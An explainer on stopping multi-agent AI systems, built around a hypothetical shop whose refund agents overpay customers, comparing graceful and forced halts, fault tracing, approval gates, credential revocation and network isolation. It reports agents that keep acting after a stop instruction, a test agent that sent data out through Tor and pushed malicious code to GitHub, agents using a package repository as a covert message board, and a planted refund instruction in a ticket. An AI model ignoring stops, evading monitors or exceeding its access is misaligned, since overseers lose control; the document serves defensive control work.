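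One of their examples resembles the refund problem. An agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user gave a new starting point. In the failed run, the agent may have acknowledged the message, but it left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. A refund agent could likewise agree that the amount is £10 and then send the £100 already in its assignment. Stopping the agents before correcting the assignments prevents this.

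### Comparing the costs for the refund run

The shop's operator has killed the orchestrator and now has three ways to deal with the refund agents. The table covers only cases where nobody restarts an agent after it stops.

| Choice | Time until the last refund | Wrong refunds still to complete | Further overpayment | Lost replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Let the agents drain the queue | About 34 seconds | 102 | £9,180 | 0 |
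| Let them finish only the open calls | About 4 seconds | Up to 12 | Up to £1,080 | 0 |
| Kill them | Up to 4 seconds, at the provider | Up to 12 | Up to £1,080 | 12 |

The shop could lose the same amount in overpayments whether it lets the open calls finish or kills the agents, but only if it kills them will it have to find out later which of the 12 customers received £100.

A simple comparison shows when the wait is worthwhile. Let *h* be the average harm per second that a kill would prevent, and *T* the number of seconds until the safe point. Let *n* be the number of actions whose outcome a kill would leave unknown, and *u* the average cost of dealing with one of them. Waiting costs *h × T* and killing costs *n × u*, so killing is better when

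*h × T > n × u*

Harm that would happen either way doesn't count towards *h*. If the agents drain the queue, they complete 90 refunds that a kill would certainly have prevented, at a cost of 90 × £90 = £8,100. Killing the agents leaves 12 refunds in an unknown state, so draining would be better only if each of these cost the shop more than £8,100 ÷ 12 = £675. Looking up a refund with the provider should cost a few pounds of staff time. It could cost more if the provider offers no lookup and the shop has to contact customers, but hardly as much as £675.

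The choice between a graceful halt and a forced halt is closer when the graceful halt only finishes open calls. The agents start nothing new, so a forced halt saves money only on refunds that the provider abandons when the connection closes. The number of those refunds depends on where the commit point falls.

| What the provider does | Refunds a kill prevents | Money saved | A kill is better if each unknown refund costs less than |
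|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completes every refund it has received | 0 | £0 | Never better |
| Commits after 1 second and drops the rest on disconnection | About 3 | £270 | £22.50 |
| Commits after 3.5 seconds and drops the rest on disconnection | 10 or 11 | About £945 | About £79 |

If each unknown refund costs £10 to sort out, all 12 cost £120. The operator should then wait if the provider completes everything it receives and kill the agents in the other two cases.

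The comparison so far assumes that the agents stop taking new work. Suppose the operator asks for a graceful halt with a 5-second limit, but the agents carry on and complete 15 more refunds, which cost £1,350. The kill at the end still leaves 12 unknown refunds, which cost another £120. A failed attempt therefore costs £1,470, compared with £120 for killing the agents straight away. Even if the provider completes every refund it has received, the graceful attempt is worthwhile only if it fails less than about 8% of the time (120 ÷ 1,470).

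A harness that checks for a stop before every tool call could meet that standard. A typed instruction is much less likely to. Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in 4 of 20 runs (20%) on Munirathinam's server. The 5% average for 11 of the models Jia and colleagues tested would pass, but the shop would have to test its own model and instructions before relying on that figure.

With other work, the same comparison can favour waiting. An agent that is halfway through moving customer records between two databases may be doing no harm, while a kill could leave records in both places or in neither. Here *h* is close to zero and *u* is high, so the operator should wait, with a time limit in case the agent hangs. If an attacker controls the agent, an immediate kill is usually better, because waiting for the safe point gives the attacker more time.

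The operator should choose the kind of halt and its time limit before the run starts, because the refund agents keep running at full speed while the operator decides. At £270 per second, a four-second decision costs £1,080, as much as all 12 open refunds combined.

The shop did neither, and nobody there has tested whether the refund agents' harness holds back new calls after a stop. The operator kills all three refund agents. The shop now has 12 refunds with unknown outcomes, 90 assignments in the queue and 258 refunds that the orchestrator never dispatched. The email agent and the stock agent are still running.

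## Deciding which agents to stop

The email agent and the stock agent are still running. The email agent could send up to 240 emails confirming a refund of £100. Whether to stop either agent depends on how far the wrong amount has spread.

An operator can halt only the agent at fault, every agent that used its output, or the whole system.

| Extent of the halt | Agents stopped in the refund run | Main drawback |
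|---|---|---|
| The faulty agent | The orchestrator | The 102 dispatched refunds and the emails go ahead |
| Everything that used its output | The orchestrator, the refund agents and the email agent | The operator has to know which agents read what |
| The whole system | All six agents | The stock agent's sound work stops too |

### Stopping the source after others have read its output

Some vendors sell the narrowest kind of halt, which stops a single agent and leaves the others running. JetStream Security's "kill switch" works this way, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*. This is enough if no other agent has used the faulty agent's output. That isn't the case in the refund run, where the refund agents have already received the wrong amount and the email agent reads it in the refund records.

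OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes "cascading failures" in its top ten for AI agents. Microsoft describes these as a single fault spreading across agents, tools and workflows. In its account of government guidance on AI agents, the law firm Reed Smith explains that a compromised agent with few permissions can affect one with many if the second agent uses the first one's output as input. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how agents that reuse each other's text can settle on one false claim and stick to it.

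Zhan and colleagues measured how soon the source must be stopped, using the smart-home assistant with the corrupted schedule. Blocking the schedule before the assistant read it prevented every faulty lamp command, and all 45 of the assistant's answers to users were correct. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had begun serving users, blocking the schedule still allowed 13 faulty commands per run, as many as with no intervention.

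When the alert came in seven other workflows, agents had issued the call for only 1 of the 76 harmful effects that a halt could still have prevented. Cancelling queued calls would have missed the other 75, because agents that had read the faulty output were going to cause them later.

Late alerts are probably common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that faults entered early. The system detected the fault in about a third of the runs, but its response never removed the faulty information. AI tools helped with the labelling, so the one-third figure is approximate.

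### What a full stop destroys

A full stop prevents a fault's later effects but also interrupts agents that the fault did not affect. In the smart-home test, blocking every device command protected the lamps but also blocked commands from an automation agent that controlled two other devices and had never read the schedule.

Rolling back has a different drawback, because it can repeat actions the agents have already taken. LangGraph can return a workflow to a checkpoint, a saved state from before the fault, and run it again from there. When Zhan and colleagues tried this, most of the sound tasks eventually finished, but LangGraph reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions. In the refund run, a repeated action could be a second payment to the same customer.

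### How Airlock traces a fault

Airlock, built by Zhan and colleagues, stops only the work that a fault has reached. To do so, it needs a record of which agent read what. Its agents hold no broker or device credentials, so they have to pass messages, shared files and external actions through the site daemon on their machine. The daemon records each one in a journal.

A central controller combines the journals into a graph, with a link from each output to every agent run that used it. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock assumes it used everything it received. Airlock also links each turn of a conversation to the next, since an agent may carry a wrong figure forward.

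When an alert identifies an output as faulty, the controller follows the links forward from it to find everything that Zhan and colleagues call "tainted". An agent run or output is tainted if it is the identified fault or if it used something that was already tainted. An agent that read a file before the error entered it is therefore not tainted.

In the shop example, the trace would start at the orchestrator's list of £100 refunds and follow the assignments to the three refund agents, then continue to the refund records and the email agent. It would not reach the stock agent, which reads no refund data.

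By default, Airlock quarantines everything tainted. It pauses the tainted agent runs, stops them from sending anything out, and holds their outputs and pending effects. Quarantine requires no calculation beyond the trace, but it can stop sound work when a tainted agent also has other tasks.

### Finding the cheapest set of blocks

Airlock's other response, the selective cut, lets tainted agents continue with anything harmless. The operator first marks some effects as protected, which means tainted work must never cause them. In the smart-home test, lamp commands were protected but chat replies were not. The controller then looks for the set of blocks that leaves no path from the fault to a protected effect, with the least estimated interruption to sound work.

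A block is useless if it arrives after the effect. Airlock therefore counts a block against an effect only if

*now + β + L < d*

Here *L* is the time a command needs to take hold on the machine concerned, *β* is a small allowance for planning, and *d* is the earliest moment the effect could happen. Airlock's defaults are 0.4 seconds for *L* and 0.05 seconds for *β*, so a block normally counts as preventing an effect only if that effect is more than 0.45 seconds away.

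A small hypothetical graph shows the calculation. One refund agent is due to send a wrong refund in 1 second, and the email agent is due to send a batch of wrong refund emails in 10 seconds. Both agents also have correct work from other jobs.

wrong refund list → refund agent → **payment, in 1 second**

wrong refund list → email agent → **refund emails, in 10 seconds**

The operator has six possible blocks. Five use the shop's own controls, while the provider needs 2 seconds to freeze a refund.

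| Block | Path it cuts | Sound tasks it stops | Takes hold after | Does it count? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Withhold the list from new readers | Neither | 0 | 0.45 s | No, both agents have read it |
| Ask the provider to freeze the refund | Payment | 0 | 2.05 s | No, the payment leaves after 1 s |
| Pause the refund agent | Payment | 2 | 0.45 s | Yes |
| Revoke permission to send refund emails | Emails | 1 | 0.45 s | Yes |
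| Pause the email agent | Emails | 6 | 0.45 s | Yes |
| Close the shop's gateway to everything | Both | 20 | 0.45 s | Yes |

Each path needs a block that takes effect before its deadline. Closing the gateway blocks both paths but stops 20 sound tasks. Pausing both agents, as quarantine would, stops 2 + 6 = 8. The least disruptive choice is to pause the refund agent and revoke the email permission, which stops 2 + 1 = 3. Without the deadline rule, the controller would choose to use the provider's freeze and revoke the email permission. That would stop only 1 sound task, but the wrong payment would go out about a second before the freeze took effect.

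With many blocks, checking every combination takes too long, because each extra block doubles the number of combinations. Zhan and colleagues prove that the general problem is computationally hard. They also show that it becomes easy when the blocks on each agent are nested, for example when pausing an agent also stops everything that revoking one of its permissions would stop. In that case, a standard network-flow algorithm finds the exact answer. Building the graph and solving it took about a tenth of a second.

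The full refund run sends three payments a second, so one or two would go out before any block could take effect, resulting in £90 or £180 of overpayment.

Estimates of *L* can also be wrong. At the busiest site in the tests, the slowest 1% of commands took about 2.3 seconds or more. Airlock therefore adds broad temporary blocks whenever its chosen cut might arrive too late. It releases the blocks the cut does not need only after every machine has confirmed the blocks and the controller has read the journals up to that point. Zhan and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, no tainted work can cause a protected effect after this confirmed containment. In the main tests, confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds.

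The evidence for the deadline rule itself is thin. When Zhan and colleagues delayed control commands by 4 seconds, a version without the rule let a wrong effect through in 1 of 12 runs, while the version with the rule let none through.

### How Airlock compared with built-in controls

Zhan and colleagues planted faults in workflows of seven agents spread over three sites and ran the same plans on A2A, LangGraph and Airlock. The workers were ordinary programs that followed fixed plans, so the researchers could check every effect against the correct result. Each control received an alert that named the true source of the fault. A run counted as clean if tainted work caused no protected effect between the alert and the end of the run.

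| Control | Clean runs | Sound work at risk that survived without redoing (median) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, block and resume | 6 of 18 | No figure |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, roll back and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
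| Airlock, selective cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Every leak that occurred after the faulty A2A agent was cancelled came from another agent that had read the bad output before the alert. The built-in controls that prevented leaks in every run did so by discarding or redoing most of the work.

The gap between 83% and 100% is less reliable than it looks. In 36 matched pairs of runs, the selective cut kept an average of only 2.9 percentage points more work than quarantine, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.46). The cut had a clear advantage only when the fault spread densely. In ten further runs where tainted agents kept taking undeclared actions and starting new tasks, quarantine kept 54% of the sound work and the selective cut kept all of it. Both methods were clean in every one of these runs.

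Another comparison, which ran several stopping rules on Airlock's own runtime, suggests that the trace contributes more than the optimisation.

| Rule | Clean runs | Sound work kept (median) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Block the faulty agent's output | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Stop every task planned to follow the fault | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Block every protected effect | 54 of 54 | 65% |
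| Quarantine everything tainted | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Hold tainted outputs and effects, but pause no agent | 54 of 54 | 94% |
| Pick blocks one at a time by value for money | 54 of 54 | 100% |
| Selective cut | 54 of 54 | 100% |

Stopping everything that the plan placed after the fault kept 38% of the sound work. Quarantine kept more than twice as much by following what agents had actually read. Once the trace was available, picking blocks one at a time did as well as finding the exact optimal set. The rule in the top row comes from *From Spark to Fire*, which filters doubtful claims before other agents accept them. This test begins after the output exists, which puts that rule at a disadvantage.

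Zhan and colleagues also tested language-model agents that prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. The researchers corrupted one booking, and every model that read it accepted it. When the root planner read the corrupted booking and nothing contained the fault, agents running on Qwen 3.8 27B sent 30 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. They sent none with either version of Airlock. Quarantine left all six users' questions unanswered, while the selective cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

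These results come from a preprint whose authors wrote the adapters for the A2A and LangGraph comparisons themselves, and the main tests ran under conditions that favoured Airlock.

### Where selective stopping breaks down

Airlock's design assumes that agents do not adapt to evade its controls. It covers mistakes, stale data and malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Zhan and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example of a fault spreading, but they did not test Airlock against agents that try to evade it.

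In the main tests, Airlock was also given the point where the fault began. An operator often sees only a symptom, such as one customer's £100 refund. In 36 runs where the alert identified only a symptom, Airlock traced backwards and ranked the true origin second every time, behind the symptom. Containment that started from the symptom was clean in 27 of those runs. It failed in all nine runs of a workflow in which the root agent's plan was wrong, because it missed the other branches that had received the plan. The refund run has the same structure, so an operator who flagged a single refund could leave two refund agents running.

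Dedicated tools for finding the origin of a failure still make many mistakes. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through complete recordings of failed runs. At best, its method named the responsible agent in 72.3% of 184 failures and the exact step in 52.7%. On a second set, in which other researchers had planted the errors, the best figures were 85.4% and 80.3%. During an incident, an operator has only a partial recording.

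Tracing also fails if the record is incomplete, because one missing link can hide everything derived beyond it. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested software that withdraws everything derived from a bad entry in an agent's memory. With a complete record, it withdrew every affected item. When they removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did.

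*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a refund as an example of the same limit. A support agent stores the belief that an order qualifies for a refund, and other agents rely on it. If the belief proves wrong, the software can follow only recorded links, and it can only flag a refund that has already gone out. Links are especially likely to be missing between organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when an error arrives from another organisation's agent, the receiving organisation cannot see or control the path it took.

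A complete record can instead lead to stopping too many agents. In a trial with three coding agents, an outdated document led to three faulty writes on a shared board, and Airlock marked 11 of the board's 22 entries as tainted. Airlock tracks which agents had access to bad data, but not whether the data changed what they did. If every agent reads the same board, a selective stop can therefore stop nearly all of them.

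Airlock's biggest weakness was handling large workflows. Zhan and colleagues ran a workflow of 63 agents 22 times. None of the runs reached confirmed containment, and only one was clean after the alert. The central database typically fell 27 to 91 seconds behind the journals. Airlock detected that it could not confirm containment and released no blocks early, but many wrong effects happened before it had detected their causes. At the shop's rate of three refunds a second, a 60-second delay would allow 180 more refunds and £16,200 in overpayment. Zhan and colleagues put the prototype's practical limit at roughly ten agents on three machines.

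Stopping the right effects does not remove wrong information already in an agent's memory. Once the smart-home assistant had the wrong schedule in its memory, it gave no correct answers under any of the controls. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes disabling the contaminated memories and replaying only the affected steps, which Airlock does not do.

### Which of the shop's agents to stop

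The shop does not have Airlock, but its operator can roughly trace the fault by checking which data each agent can read. The refund agents received the wrong amount directly, so killing them was right. The email agent reads the refund records, so it should stop sending refund emails. If it also sends delivery notices, those can continue as long as the shop can revoke its permission to send refund emails separately.

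The stock agent can keep running if its tools give it no access to refund data and it shares no memory or message board with the other agents. The operator also has to be confident that the fault is only the wrong amount, because the stock agent's assignment came from the same orchestrator. If an attacker controlled the orchestrator, every assignment it wrote would be suspect, and the trace would reach all five sub-agents.

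Let *p* be the chance that the fault has reached the stock agent, *D* the damage it would then do, and *W* the cost of stopping it. Stopping it is the better choice when

*p × D > W*

Suppose a stock agent could place £5,000 of wrong orders if it were corrupted, and pausing it for an hour would cost the shop £50. The operator should then pause it if the chance that it is corrupted is above 1%. A quick check of the agent's permissions might justify an estimate below 1%, but a guess would not.

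A full stop is still right when the operator cannot tell where the fault began, when harm grows faster than anyone can trace it, when agents can act or share data by routes that nobody records, or when agents may be trying to evade control. Guidance issued in May 2026 by the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and three other countries is broadly consistent with this. As TinyFish quotes it, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

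If the agents can pause and resume, a full stop can be short. The operator can pause every agent, check what each one has read, and release the sound ones, much as Airlock releases its temporary blocks. This is far less disruptive than killing and restarting every agent.

The shop's operator checks the stock agent's tools, finds no route to the refund data and leaves that agent running. The email agent has no other duties, so the operator pauses it. The 90 queued assignments are also tainted, so the operator still has to keep them from going out.

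## Blocking actions from outside the agents

The shop's operator has killed the orchestrator and the refund agents, but 90 assignments for £100 refunds are still in the durable queue. If a supervisor program restarts the refund agents, they can send all 90 refunds in about 30 seconds. The operator needs a way to block the refunds that works no matter what the agents do.

A gate in front of the payment provider could block the refunds. The operator could also revoke the credentials that authorize them, or use network isolation to cut the connections between agents and other systems, including the servers that run their models. None of these barriers can recall the 12 refunds the provider already has. They differ in how quickly they take effect and in what can bypass them.

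### SoundGate's four rules

Khan wrote SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the agents, to fix the late effects and failed approval pauses that *Stop Means Stop* documents. A wrapper around each tool requests permission from SoundGate before the tool changes anything outside the system, and allows the change only if SoundGate returns "release".

Each request names the run it belongs to, states whether a person has to approve the action, and carries an idempotency key. This key is an identifier that stays the same when an agent sends the same action again, so that the receiver carries it out only once. The shop could build its keys from order numbers. SoundGate then makes its checks in a fixed order:

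1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this key in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The checks enforce four rules: hold an action until a decision is made, refuse it after rejection, carry it out only once, and refuse it after the run is cancelled. The cancellation rule takes precedence, so a late approval can't release a refund from a cancelled run.

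The cancellation rule lets the shop block the refunds from outside the agents. One command marks the run as cancelled, and SoundGate then refuses each of the 90 refunds when an agent submits it. If a blocking tool is still running on its worker thread and requests permission after the cancellation, SoundGate refuses that request too.

The fence depends on how the shop labels its runs. If a restarted refund agent gave the queued work a new run label, SoundGate would treat the work as part of a different run and release it. The shop therefore has to store the original label with each queued assignment. The duplicate rule also applies only within a run, because Khan wanted unrelated runs to be able to reuse a key without blocking each other. As a result, a new run could pay a customer whom the old run had already paid.

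A key based on the framework's call number can miss a repeated refund, because some frameworks issue a new number when they repeat a step. A key computed from the tool's inputs stays the same when a step is repeated but changes if the amount does, so a £10 refund would not count as a duplicate of a £100 one. If two different refunds share a key by mistake, SoundGate refuses the second. The customer isn't paid, but the shop can see the refusal.

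### Why parallel steps force a choice

Khan argues that a framework cannot combine parallel effects with a reliable approval pause unless something outside the step's schedule controls those effects. The argument depends on the behaviour that Khan found in the frameworks: parallel branches complete their effects independently, an approval request pauses only its own branch, and nobody can answer the request until the framework returns control.

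Suppose a refund is waiting for approval while a parallel branch is about to email the customer. Unless something delays the email, it can go out during the pause. The framework's scheduler could delay it, but then every branch with an effect has to wait for the approval, and the step no longer runs its effects in parallel. The alternative is a gate, a separate component that checks each effect and releases it only after a decision.

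Developers sometimes run actions in sequence. The agent supplied with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, keeps only the first tool call in each turn and drops the rest. That prevents the problem within one agent, but the shop's three refund agents would still act in parallel.

Khan presents this as a map of the design options, not as a proof that frameworks can't fix the problem. A framework could build a gate into its own code. But a single external gate works with every framework a company uses, so the company doesn't have to wait for each maintainer to release a fix. A company that uses only one framework would gain less from this.

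SoundGate also relies on the developer to mark which actions need approval. It holds only those actions and has no setting that pauses a whole run. If the shop marked the refunds but not the emails, SoundGate would release the email while the operator was still considering the refund. Holding only marked actions lets agents keep reading data while an action waits, but they may plan their next actions using data that the pending decision will change.

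### How SoundGate performed

In 1,200 live runs on LangGraph, 215 effects occurred during approval pauses, but none did when the same runs went through SoundGate. There were also no such leaks in 300 gated runs on LlamaIndex Workflows, 300 on LangGraph.js, or 400 in which a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund.

The figure of 0 in 1,200 is less impressive than it looks, because only the 215 runs in which the model requested the dangerous combination tested the gate. The scripted operator rejected the held actions, so a gate that followed its own rules had to release none of them. The runs show that the gate and its wrapper work with real models and unmodified frameworks, but they don't measure how often a company's developers would connect every tool correctly.

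A gate could also pass such a test by refusing everything, so Khan ran 20 τ-bench shop conversations with and without the gate, using GPT-4o as the agent and approving every action automatically. SoundGate released all 20 actions that changed data. It delayed each by a median of 1.1 milliseconds, and 3.3 at most, in conversations that typically lasted about 37 seconds. The agent's score differed between the two versions in 8 of the 20 conversations, and the gated version did better in 3 of those. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models. This is plausible because the gate refused nothing, but 20 conversations are too few to rule out a small effect on success.

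At the shop, a 1.1-millisecond delay would add about 0.03% to a four-second refund call. A production gate should also save its decisions to disk before answering, because a crash could otherwise erase the cancellation. In Khan's load tests, saving to disk raised the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds, still far less than the time a person needs to approve a refund.

### What Khan verified

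Khan applied formal methods, which check a program's logic mathematically, to the part of SoundGate that decides whether to release an effect. Most of this work was on a simplified model of the gate.

| Method | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | The model's logic, handling one request at a time | All 11 items verified |
| TLA+ with the TLC checker | Every order of requests in a small system | About 75 million states, no violations |
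| TLAPS | The same rules for any number of runs and keys | All 68 proof obligations met |
| Loom | The actual program, with two threads competing | 3 scenarios, no failures |
| Comparison testing | The actual program against the model | 12 million operations, no differences |

The comparison tests are good evidence that the program matches the model, but they don't prove it. The work found real bugs. In one, an agent could resubmit a held action with the approval requirement switched off. SoundGate would release it, and a later approval could release it again. In another, SoundGate could record a late rejection for an action it had already released, so an operator might have concluded from the record that a refund never went out.

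The proofs don't cover the operating system, the standard software libraries or the wrappers that connect tools to the gate. They also don't guarantee that anyone will answer an approval request. Khan tested a separate timer that rejects a held action if no one answers within a time limit.

### Actions that never reach the gate

All of SoundGate's guarantees depend on every effect passing through it. If a developer forgets to wrap a refund tool, that tool can send refunds without permission. The Python wrapper is only 22 lines long, but the developer has to find every tool that changes something outside the system, which Khan considers the main burden of adopting the gate. Khan's program for finding unwrapped calls can miss calls that the code selects at runtime or that other libraries make internally.

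The operating system can provide a stronger safeguard. Khan confined tools on Linux so that they could reach only SoundGate's network address. An unwrapped tool then failed with a network error instead of quietly completing its action. A tool can also cause effects without using the network, such as by writing a file that another program acts on. Khan tested three such channels. An unconfined tool succeeded through all three, and Linux blocked them all once Khan applied a stricter profile.

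This confinement would stop the shop from sending refunds through SoundGate's wrapper. The wrapper gets permission and then performs the action itself, but a tool that can reach only the gate can't reach the payment provider. The shop would need a separate program beside the gate to send approved refunds. This problem didn't arise in Khan's confined tests because the scripted agents needed no outside service.

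With Khan's wrapper, an agent might receive a release just before the operator cancels the run and send the refund just after. A gateway that sends the refunds itself could prevent this by checking for a cancellation immediately before sending, as Zhan and colleagues' gateway does.

Some payment providers first reserve the money and collect it later. A gate can block the collection after the operator cancels the run, but the reservation stays in place until somebody releases it.

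The gate also has to keep running. When Khan killed it mid-session, the wrapper blocked the next action. After a restart, the gate still blocked duplicates of actions it had released before the crash. If the shop's gate broke, correct refunds would be blocked along with wrong ones, which is safer than letting them all through.

### Withdrawing credentials

Withdrawing a credential doesn't require a wrapper around each tool, because the outside service rejects requests that use it. Withdrawal affects every program that uses the credential, including any agent the operator has forgotten about.

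How quickly revoking an agent's credentials takes effect depends on how the service checks them. Some services look up each credential when a request arrives, so they refuse it soon after the operator revokes it. Others accept a signed token with an expiry time and check the signature without contacting the issuer. Revoking the agent's access then prevents it from getting a new token, but the old one may work until it expires. A service may also cache the result of an earlier check and keep accepting a revoked credential for a while.

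If a restarted refund agent could still use a token with five minutes left, it would send all 90 refunds, at three a second, long before the token expired. If the token had ten seconds left, the agent would send about 30, and the shop would overpay by £2,700.

Agents may also keep their access through credentials derived from the one the operator revokes. A program may exchange a long-lived key for a temporary session, and revoking the key doesn't always end the session. Similarly, removing an SSH key (a credential for logging in to another computer) prevents new logins but leaves existing ones open. If an orchestrator passes a token to its sub-agents, the operator needs to know whether revoking the orchestrator's access also invalidates the sub-agents' copies.

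The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on AI agents in August 2026. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. If the refund agents had their own identities, the shop could revoke their access without stopping refunds at its tills.

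The NCSC also suggests that a proxy, a program that relays requests, can add the credential so that the agent never holds it. The agent then has no credential to copy or pass on, and the operator can block the agent at the proxy without waiting for a token to expire. The shop's gateway could serve as this proxy and check for cancelled runs at the same time.

### Cutting the network

Network isolation blocks requests by their route, so it can stop a refund agent whose credential still works. It takes effect once the new rule reaches every machine that runs an agent. Some firewalls check only new connections, so an agent could keep sending refunds over one that was already open. The operator should therefore also close existing connections.

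Isolation works best if network access was restricted before anything went wrong. Turner reports that the NCSC recommends denying network access by default where possible and allowing only the connections an agent needs. The operator can then stop the refund agents by removing the payment provider from the list of allowed connections. Otherwise, while refunds are going out, the operator has to find every route the agents might use.

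A permitted connection can still carry unwanted traffic. The OpenAI agents were supposed to have access to the package repository they used as a message board. Where a list of allowed addresses gives too little control, the NCSC suggests proxies that can interpret the service's traffic and ask a person to approve communication outside the agreed limits. It also warns that agents may find and exploit mistakes in these controls, and recommends several layers of isolation.

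### The NCSC on emergency shutdown

The NCSC says organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on autonomous agents. Turner reports that this may take more than stopping the AI process. The guidance calls for controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

Cutting the link to the model stops an agent from choosing further actions, even if the operator can't find all of its processes. But the harness may still carry out tool calls it has already received, and parts of the system written as ordinary code don't need a model. If the shop's refund agents used a simple program to read the queue and send payments, cutting the model link would not stop the 90 refunds. The operator would also have to cut the route to the payment provider.

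The NCSC advises keeping agents, their supporting infrastructure and model servers separate where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Separation should make it easier to cut off one group of agents without shutting down a model server that other work relies on. The strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction has no external access and a locally hosted model. At that level, blocking the internet connection leaves the agent connected to its model, so the operator also has to cut the internal link between them.

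The NCSC plans to replace this interim guidance with formal guidance. Turner's account describes what organisations should be able to do but gives no time limit for "immediately" and no test for whether a shutdown has worked. The shop would have to set its own time limit, and should set it in seconds because overpayments accrue at £270 per second.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, shows how an agent can affect outside systems before anyone stops it. AISI reports that its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all related evaluations. By then, the agent had already submitted a malicious code change to a real public project on GitHub. Stopping the evaluations could prevent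 further actions, but it could not withdraw the change from an outside service.

Outside services can help block an agent's actions if they can tell whose agent it is. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* includes the agency's advice to make it as easy as possible for others to identify where an agent's activity comes from. A payment provider that could recognise the refund agents' requests could refuse them, even if the shop had lost control of the machines sending them.

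### Work running on remote services

Suppose one of the refund agents had passed part of its list to another company's agent. That agent might use its own credentials and send payments from its own network. The shop could close its gateway, revoke its keys and isolate all its machines without affecting those payments. Isolating the machines could even make things worse, since the shop might need the connection to send a cancellation.

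A gate can block a remote agent's payments only if the agent has to send them back through the gate. The shop could require this by never giving the other company authority to pay customers directly. The remote agent would return a list of proposed refunds, and the shop's gateway would issue them. If the shop has already given the other company that authority, it has to ask the company to stop.

### What a commercial kill switch should document

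Security companies also sell kill switches for agents, but buyers can't tell from the name which barrier a product uses. JetStream Security's kill switch, for example, stops a single agent. Another product might end a process, revoke access or isolate a computer, and each of these methods leaves different gaps.

The vendor's documentation should therefore specify what the switch blocks, how long it takes, and what happens to requests already sent. A buyer can check these claims with harmless test actions, much as Khan tested the frameworks. For example, a buyer can press the switch while a slow tool is running, then check the receiving service to see whether the tool's action still took effect. A buyer can also leave an assignment in a queue, press the switch and restart the agent, or try a copied token after the vendor's console reports that access has ended. The console's report alone is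 poor evidence, since several frameworks Khan tested reported that an action was cancelled before it took effect anyway.

The buyer also has to decide who may use the switch. In comments published by Professional Security, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx argues that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". The agents in the refund run would have processed the whole list before most meetings could begin.

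### Closing the gateway on the refund run

The barriers compare as follows.

| Barrier | What it stops | How quickly it works | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Effects that agents submit under the stopped run | From the next request, usually within milliseconds | Released requests, tools that bypass the gate, and remote agents with their own route |
| Credential withdrawal | New requests that need the credential | At once, or when tokens and cached checks expire | Accepted requests, surviving sessions, and remote agents with their own credentials |
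| Network isolation | Traffic between the isolated machines and the blocked services | When the rule reaches every machine | Accepted requests, open connections that the rule spares, permitted routes, and remote work |

The gate suits the refund run best, provided all refunds pass through the shop's gateway and the queued assignments carry the original run's label. It works faster than waiting for a token to expire, and it doesn't affect the tills or the stock agent. If the operator doubts either condition, also withdrawing the refund agents' credential would add protection with little disruption, as long as the tills use a different one.

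The shop's operator marks the run as cancelled at the gateway. A few seconds later, a supervisor program restarts the refund agents, which begin working through the queue. The gateway rejects all 90 refunds, preventing £8,100 in overpayments. It would also reject the other 258 refunds if a restarted orchestrator dispatched them under the same label.

The agents receive each refusal as an ordinary tool result, and an agent could mistake it for a completed refund. The gateway records every refusal itself so the shop doesn't have to rely on the agents' reports. The 12 refunds already with the provider passed the gateway before the operator closed it, and their outcomes are still unknown.

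## Saving state, and the order in which to halt, isolate and record

The shop still doesn't know what happened to the 12 refunds that had already reached the provider, and some of the information that would help it find out was lost when the operator killed the agents. To avoid such losses, an operator needs to record what the system was doing, either as evidence or so that it can resume. This is called state capture. Halting and isolating can both destroy state, so the order of the three steps matters.

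### What to save

An agent's conversation is the obvious thing to keep, but it covers only part of what the shop needs.

| What to save | Why the shop needs it | How the shop can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's task table | To separate refunds it had dispatched from those it hadn't | The table exists only in memory when the process ends |
| Each agent's transcript | To find where £100 replaced £10 and who acted on it | Clean-up code erases it |
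| Open tool calls and their idempotency keys | To ask the provider about each of the 12 refunds | The agent dies before writing them to disk |
| Queue contents | To know which refunds were waiting | Restarted agents take the assignments |
| Issued credentials, including copies held by sub-agents | To know what to revoke | An agent obtains one and fails before noting it |
| Scheduled jobs | To find work that will start later | Nobody looks for them until they run |
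| Files | To see the customer list as the agents read it | Agents overwrite them, or a temporary machine disappears |
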